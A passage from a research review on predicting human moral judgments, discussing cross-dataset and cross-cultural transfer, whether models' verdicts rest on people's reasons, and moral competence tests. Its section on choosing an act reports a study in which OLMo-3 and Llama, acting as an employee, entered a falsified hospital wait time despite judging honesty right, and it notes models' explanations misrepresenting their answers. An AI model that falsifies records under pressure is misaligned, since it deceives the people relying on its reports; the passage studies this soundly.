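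More recent studies have mostly tested systems that detect which moral foundation a text expresses. These systems don't predict verdicts, but their labels are similar across datasets, which makes transfer easier to measure. *Less Is Moral* (2026) repeatedly trained a detector called CHARM on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. CHARM scored an average of 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its lowest scores were 0.77 on Social Chemistry and 0.73 on the Moral Integrity Corpus. Social Chemistry, the main source of Delphi's training data, therefore seems to be among the hardest datasets to transfer to.

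More training data doesn't necessarily help on a new dataset. *MoVa* (2025) compared a GPT-4o-mini model fine-tuned on 30,000 examples with a carefully prompted model, and prompting gave the best result in 12 of 20 comparisons on new datasets.

Perfect scores within one dataset can also come from patterns in the wording. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) tested whether classifiers could tell if a moral question was about rules or consequences. Two classifiers based on word frequencies were right 100% of the time on the original questions, but only 50% and 44% of the time after the researchers rewrote them. A classifier that used a language model's internal activations was right 59% of the time on the rewritten questions.

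### Other raters

The best evidence that populations differ comes from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars, which collected 40 million decisions. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives scores for four countries on a scale from 0 (the weakest preference among 117 countries) to 1 (the strongest).

| Preference for saving | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
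|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher-status people | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means its preference for saving more people was the weakest of the 117, not that its participants were indifferent. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, so some of the differences between countries may reflect who took part.

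These differences suggest that a predictor trained on American answers would make systematic errors about Chinese ones, but they don't show how many. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a moral predictor on one country's judgments and tested it on another's. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) comes close, because it fits a separate 24-weight model to each of 137 countries' Moral Machine answers. Researchers could use each country's weights to predict every other country's answers, which would give 18,632 tests of transfer.

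The weights alone would also allow a rough estimate. If $\theta$ is the angle between two countries' lists of weights, their models agree on a share of about $1-\theta/\pi$ of randomly generated dilemmas. Two lists with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would still disagree on about 14%. (This approximation is not from the paper.)

Other recent work tests whether language models can already predict how different populations judge. *SimBench* (2025) includes Moral Machine answers from 492,921 people, grouped by country, for models to predict. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models' moral judgments in six languages, partly with data collected from native speakers. These tests are useful for evaluating direct prompting, but they can't show whether ratings from one population help to predict another's.

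Correcting for a population's general strictness would probably not be enough. Ren and colleagues found that annotators with similar tendencies when labelling care could have opposite ones when labelling fairness. If populations differ in the same way, a predictor would need some ratings from each population on several kinds of act.

Most participants in COMETH's survey were Spanish or French, so researchers could run a small first test by training on one nationality's ratings and testing on the other's. Each scenario would have only about seven Spanish and six French raters, which is too few for reliable majority labels but enough to compare average ratings across 300 scenarios. Success would still be weak evidence that predictions transfer between countries less similar than France and Spain.

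### Choosing an act

The hardest test is to have a model choose an action instead of judging one. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared language models' judgments with their choices in 248 scenarios with some pressure to do wrong. In one, a hospital will get a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes, and the bonus would save three jobs, including Dana's. Dana enters the figures. As an observer, OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When it had to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

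OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap. Tulu 3, which another organisation trained from the same base weights as Llama, showed no detectable gap, so the later training seems to affect the gap a great deal.

Part of the gap may come from the test format. The models could reason before they judged, but had to choose an action immediately by giving a single letter. Reasoning about the stakes before acting made both models' actions more consistent with their judgments. The format alone does not explain the effect of pressure, because the scenarios without pressure used the same format.

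None of these models had learned from ratings like COMETH's, so the study doesn't show whether such training would change how a model acts. It does show that even a model's own verdict can predict its choice poorly. Researchers could separately test whether people's verdicts predict their choices by using MoralChoice, whose dilemmas already ask what "I" should do. Half of a new panel would say what they would do, and the other half would judge someone who had done it. Researchers would then train a predictor only on the judgments and test it on the choices.

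## Checking whether matching verdicts rest on the same reasons

A predictor can give the right verdict because of the wrong feature, and ordinary test cases may never expose this. Suppose that in half of the thefts in a training set, the thief takes food and urgently needs it, and people support the theft. In the other half, the thief takes something other than food and doesn't urgently need it, and people blame the thief. Two predictors could match all these verdicts, one by learning to support thefts out of need and the other by learning to support thefts of food.

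| Theft | Food | Urgent need | "Need" predictor | "Food" predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases, first half | yes | yes | support | support |
| Training cases, second half | no | no | blame | blame |
| A parent takes insulin for a sick child | no | yes | support | blame |
| A rich diner leaves without paying for lobster | yes | no | blame | support |

The two predictors agree on every training case and on every held-out case from the same collection, but disagree on both new cases. More data of the same kind would not show which predictor is right. In a model that adds up weighted features, the training cases determine only the sum of the two weights, because the features always occur together. An L2 penalty like COMETH's splits the sum equally, since $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is smallest for a given sum when $w_1 = w_2$. If blame is −1 and support is 1, the model starts at −1 and adds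 1 for each feature, so it rates both new cases 0, which is wrong for both if people care only about need.

A "reason" can mean the feature a verdict depends on, as in this example, or the explanation someone gives for the verdict. The feature determines how a predictor generalises, but most studies have measured explanations because they are much easier to collect.

### The whistleblower's motives

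*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models' judgments of a whistleblowing story with those people had given in an earlier survey. In the story, a physician bills an insurer for services he never provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper. Each of 125 people read one of these four endings, then rated Dr Bauer's motives and character on six-point scales. Each model answered 200 times per ending, playing respondents of varying age and gender. A second sample of 742 people read a slightly different version.

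The models' average character ratings for the four endings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 in the first sample. This is weak evidence by itself, since two sets of four random numbers would correlate above 0.90 about one time in 20. The next table, which is more informative, shows how much each average rating changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any way instead of keeping quiet.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
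|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

DeepSeek-V3's character judgments were closest to people's, but they rested on partly different reasons. People thought a whistleblower acted more from duty and with more hostility toward the colleague, but not from a stronger wish to help others. All five models inferred a stronger wish to help. Even the smallest increase, Llama's +0.65, lies outside the 95% interval for people's change on that motive (−0.50 to 0.48).

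Perceived hostility was also less closely linked to character ratings in the models than in people. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. The link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and in most models each extra point went with a character rating between 0.07 points lower and 0.01 points higher. If the links are causal, a new version of the story that made Dr Bauer's hostility obvious and raised perceived hostility by three points would lower people's ratings of his character by about 0.4 points and most models' by 0.2 at most. Nobody has run this test, and the difference would be modest. The models' ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which can weaken such links artificially, and the study used only one story.

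### The principles that people and models cite

The leading models in the study by Machidon and colleagues matched 88 to 89% of the majority labels. For three of the five question types, the models and the three people who judged each item also chose reasons from a fixed list. For example, when they judged that an everyday act was wrong, they could pick any of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises.

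The researchers measured overlap in the chosen principles by dividing the number that both judges picked by the number that at least one of them picked. If one judge cites harm and respect and the other cites only harm, the overlap is 1/2. For questions with a single reason, they counted how often two judges chose the same one.

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
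|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Machidon and colleagues rightly conclude that agreement on labels can hide different moral grounds, but people also disagree a lot with one another about the grounds. In each row, the overlap between a model and a person is 83 to 89% of the overlap between two people. These ratios are not in the paper. The "model" column includes four smaller open models, which may have lowered its figures.

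Differences that are consistently in the same direction are stronger evidence. In one example, a driver is asked whether he has to pay cash at a toll booth and says he doesn't, because he stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

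If those answers reflect what the verdicts depend on, people and models should disagree about an excuse that is admirable but irrelevant. For example, the driver could say he doesn't have to pay because he gave blood that morning. A predictor that rejects excuses only when they involve wrongdoing would accept this one. Current models would very probably reject it, which suggests that the reason a model picks from a list can be a poor guide to how it reaches its verdicts.

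### Whether the stated reasoning fits the choice

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared models' arguments with their choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and collected over 600 answers. Other language models sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for human adults.

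The models' arguments mostly matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave arguments from the top stages but made choices that the researchers considered typical of lower ones. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and describe it as logical incoherence.

That description is too strong for what they measured. Kohlberg's stages classify justifications, and a person at almost any stage could decide either way on stealing the drug. An argument from universal rights contradicts a supposedly low-stage choice only if the argument supports a different choice. People could check this by reading each argument with its conclusion removed and guessing the choice, but no human scored the answers in this study.

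Even if a model's argument fit its verdict perfectly, that would not show that the argument produced the verdict, since a model can write a good argument for a verdict it reached in some other way. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented what had determined the answer.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, published an article in *Nature* about what tests of moral ability can establish. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, their central distinction is between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which means producing those answers based on morally relevant considerations. The group argues that competence is probably the best evidence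 that a system will keep performing well at scale, and that current tests fail to establish competence.

They propose several changes to the tests:

- Researchers should write questions that models cannot have met in training, including some for which the expected answer is wrong. One of their examples is an odd family relationship that results from artificial insemination.
- They should repeat each question in other wordings and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it was open-ended.
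- They should swap details in and out, some relevant and some not. A lie to one's spouse is usually acceptable if it hides a surprise party, but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.
- Different cultures may need different tests, perhaps through an international effort.

The swapped details are a form of paired test. But for a system like COMETH, the relevant features are the ones that affect raters, whether or not they should. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, so it would not count as good at maths. Similarly, a system might predict moral judgments perfectly without being morally competent, or be competent and predict them badly.

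### Stories that do not point to what matters

Kilov and colleagues also tested whether models can identify the morally relevant features of a scenario. They gave six models and a group of ordinary people 12 scenarios from published collections. Each had to name the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four models did better than the human group at naming the relevant features, and none did worse.

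The second experiment used 12 new scenarios without loaded words and with many irrelevant details. In one, printed in an extended version of the study by Kilov and colleagues (2025), a man named Ethan visits the home of people who want to adopt a cat. The text mentions the weather, a passing train, barking dogs, and three thin children in worn clothes who try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him to keep the rest to himself. The question is what else he should do, and the important fact is that the children may be neglected.

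This time three models did worse than ordinary people at naming the relevant features. The published coefficients imply that assessors preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 41% of the time, down from 53% in the first experiment. The figure was 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people.

The experiment doesn't show why the three models did worse, because the new scenarios were both cluttered and unfamiliar. The researchers also selected the best of several human answers. The assessors rated professional philosophers no higher than anyone else, which raises some doubt about how well the assessors could recognise good moral analysis. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier.

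Still, the problem that Kilov and colleagues identify applies to COMETH. Short scenarios make it obvious what matters, because they leave out everything else and use words such as "steal" and "lie". In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on language models' ethical abilities and found that the vast majority used such scenarios. COMETH's sentence about the farmer mentions little besides the shooting, the stranger, the barn and the hour. Training on such sentences doesn't require a predictor to ignore irrelevant details, such as a passing train. Its feature extractor might list "cat adoption" and "warm day" as features of Ethan's visit and miss the children.

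This would be easy to test. Researchers could expand each of COMETH's scenarios into a paragraph by adding irrelevant details, have people rate a sample of both versions, and check whether the feature marks stay the same.

More recent evidence is more encouraging. Chiu et al. (2026), in *MoReBench*, scored models' answers to moral dilemmas against lists, written by human experts, of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, gave models the experts' task of writing the lists. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89% of the experts' points, while the same models' ordinary answers covered only 68 to 72%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests had failed to bring out the models' knowledge.

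But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also reached 81%, compared with 54% for its ordinary answers. Since such a small model does almost as well as the strongest ones, the task probably measures the ability to list plausible considerations more than the ability to pick out the important ones. The scenarios were also already presented as dilemmas, unlike Ethan's visit. For short, clear texts, the result is encouraging for COMETH's feature step, which also asks a model to list things rather than judge them.

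### What COMETH's feature weights explain

Morlat and colleagues present interpretability as one of COMETH's main contributions. They write that COMETH reveals how individual features, such as explicit consent to euthanasia, contribute to human moral judgments.

The weights reflect how well each feature helps sort scenarios into contexts, which is different from how much it moved the raters. If most of the patients who consent are also in severe pain, consent may get a large weight even though raters were responding to the pain. A feature that matters to raters can also get no useful weight. Every euthanasia scenario involves a death, or at least a decision to bring one about, so a feature for death could not help tell the contexts apart, even though the death is surely the main reason anyone objects. The weights can at best explain differences between the scenarios in the collection.

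They also depend on the language model's marks, including doubtful ones such as "armed attacker" for the farmer's stranger.

An experiment could settle whether consent really matters to raters. The following design is a proposal.

1. Researchers take 20 euthanasia scenarios in which the patient explicitly consents. For each they write a second version in which nobody asked the patient, and change nothing else.
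2. They recruit 120 people. Each person rates one version of every scenario, ten with consent and ten without, so each version gets 60 ratings.
3. They calculate how much the average rating falls without consent, and compare this with the fall that COMETH predicts.
4. They repeat the experiment for a feature with a small weight, which should change the ratings little.

This takes 2,400 ratings per feature. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error for one pair is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.64/60} \approx 0.15$, and for the average of 20 pairs it is about 0.03. An average fall of 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1 would therefore be clearly detectable.

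"Fruit from stall" would be another good feature to test. If people judge stealing fruit and stealing bread alike, the feature works only as a sign of food or hunger, and COMETH could predict the wrong verdict for a thief who takes expensive fruit to sell.

A clear result would show that a feature affects judgments. To learn whether raters are aware of this effect, researchers would also have to ask them.

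### When a correct verdict is enough

Some users of a predictor hardly need to know the reasons behind its predictions. A psychologist with 1,000 draft scenarios may want to use one to find the 50 that will divide people most. She will survey people about those 50 anyway, so a wrong prediction wastes a few survey questions. Wu and Dreher likewise accept that language models may be useful for predicting some average responses, even if they are poor models of how people judge.

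People's stated reasons are also a doubtful standard. The two annotators with an overlap of 0.42 may have had different reasons, so the overlap doesn't prove that either was mistaken about their own. But in the experiments that inspired Shaw and colleagues, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful, and hardly anyone would give that as a reason for helping. A model that cited exactly the principles people cite could still miss part of what affects their judgments.

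This is a good objection to requiring that models and people cite the same principles. It applies much less to experiments that change one feature of a scenario and collect new ratings, because these show what a judgment depends on without relying on anyone's explanation of it. Such experiments matter most when the predictor is used as a reward signal, because the system being trained may try unusual acts in which features that always occurred together in the survey appear separately.
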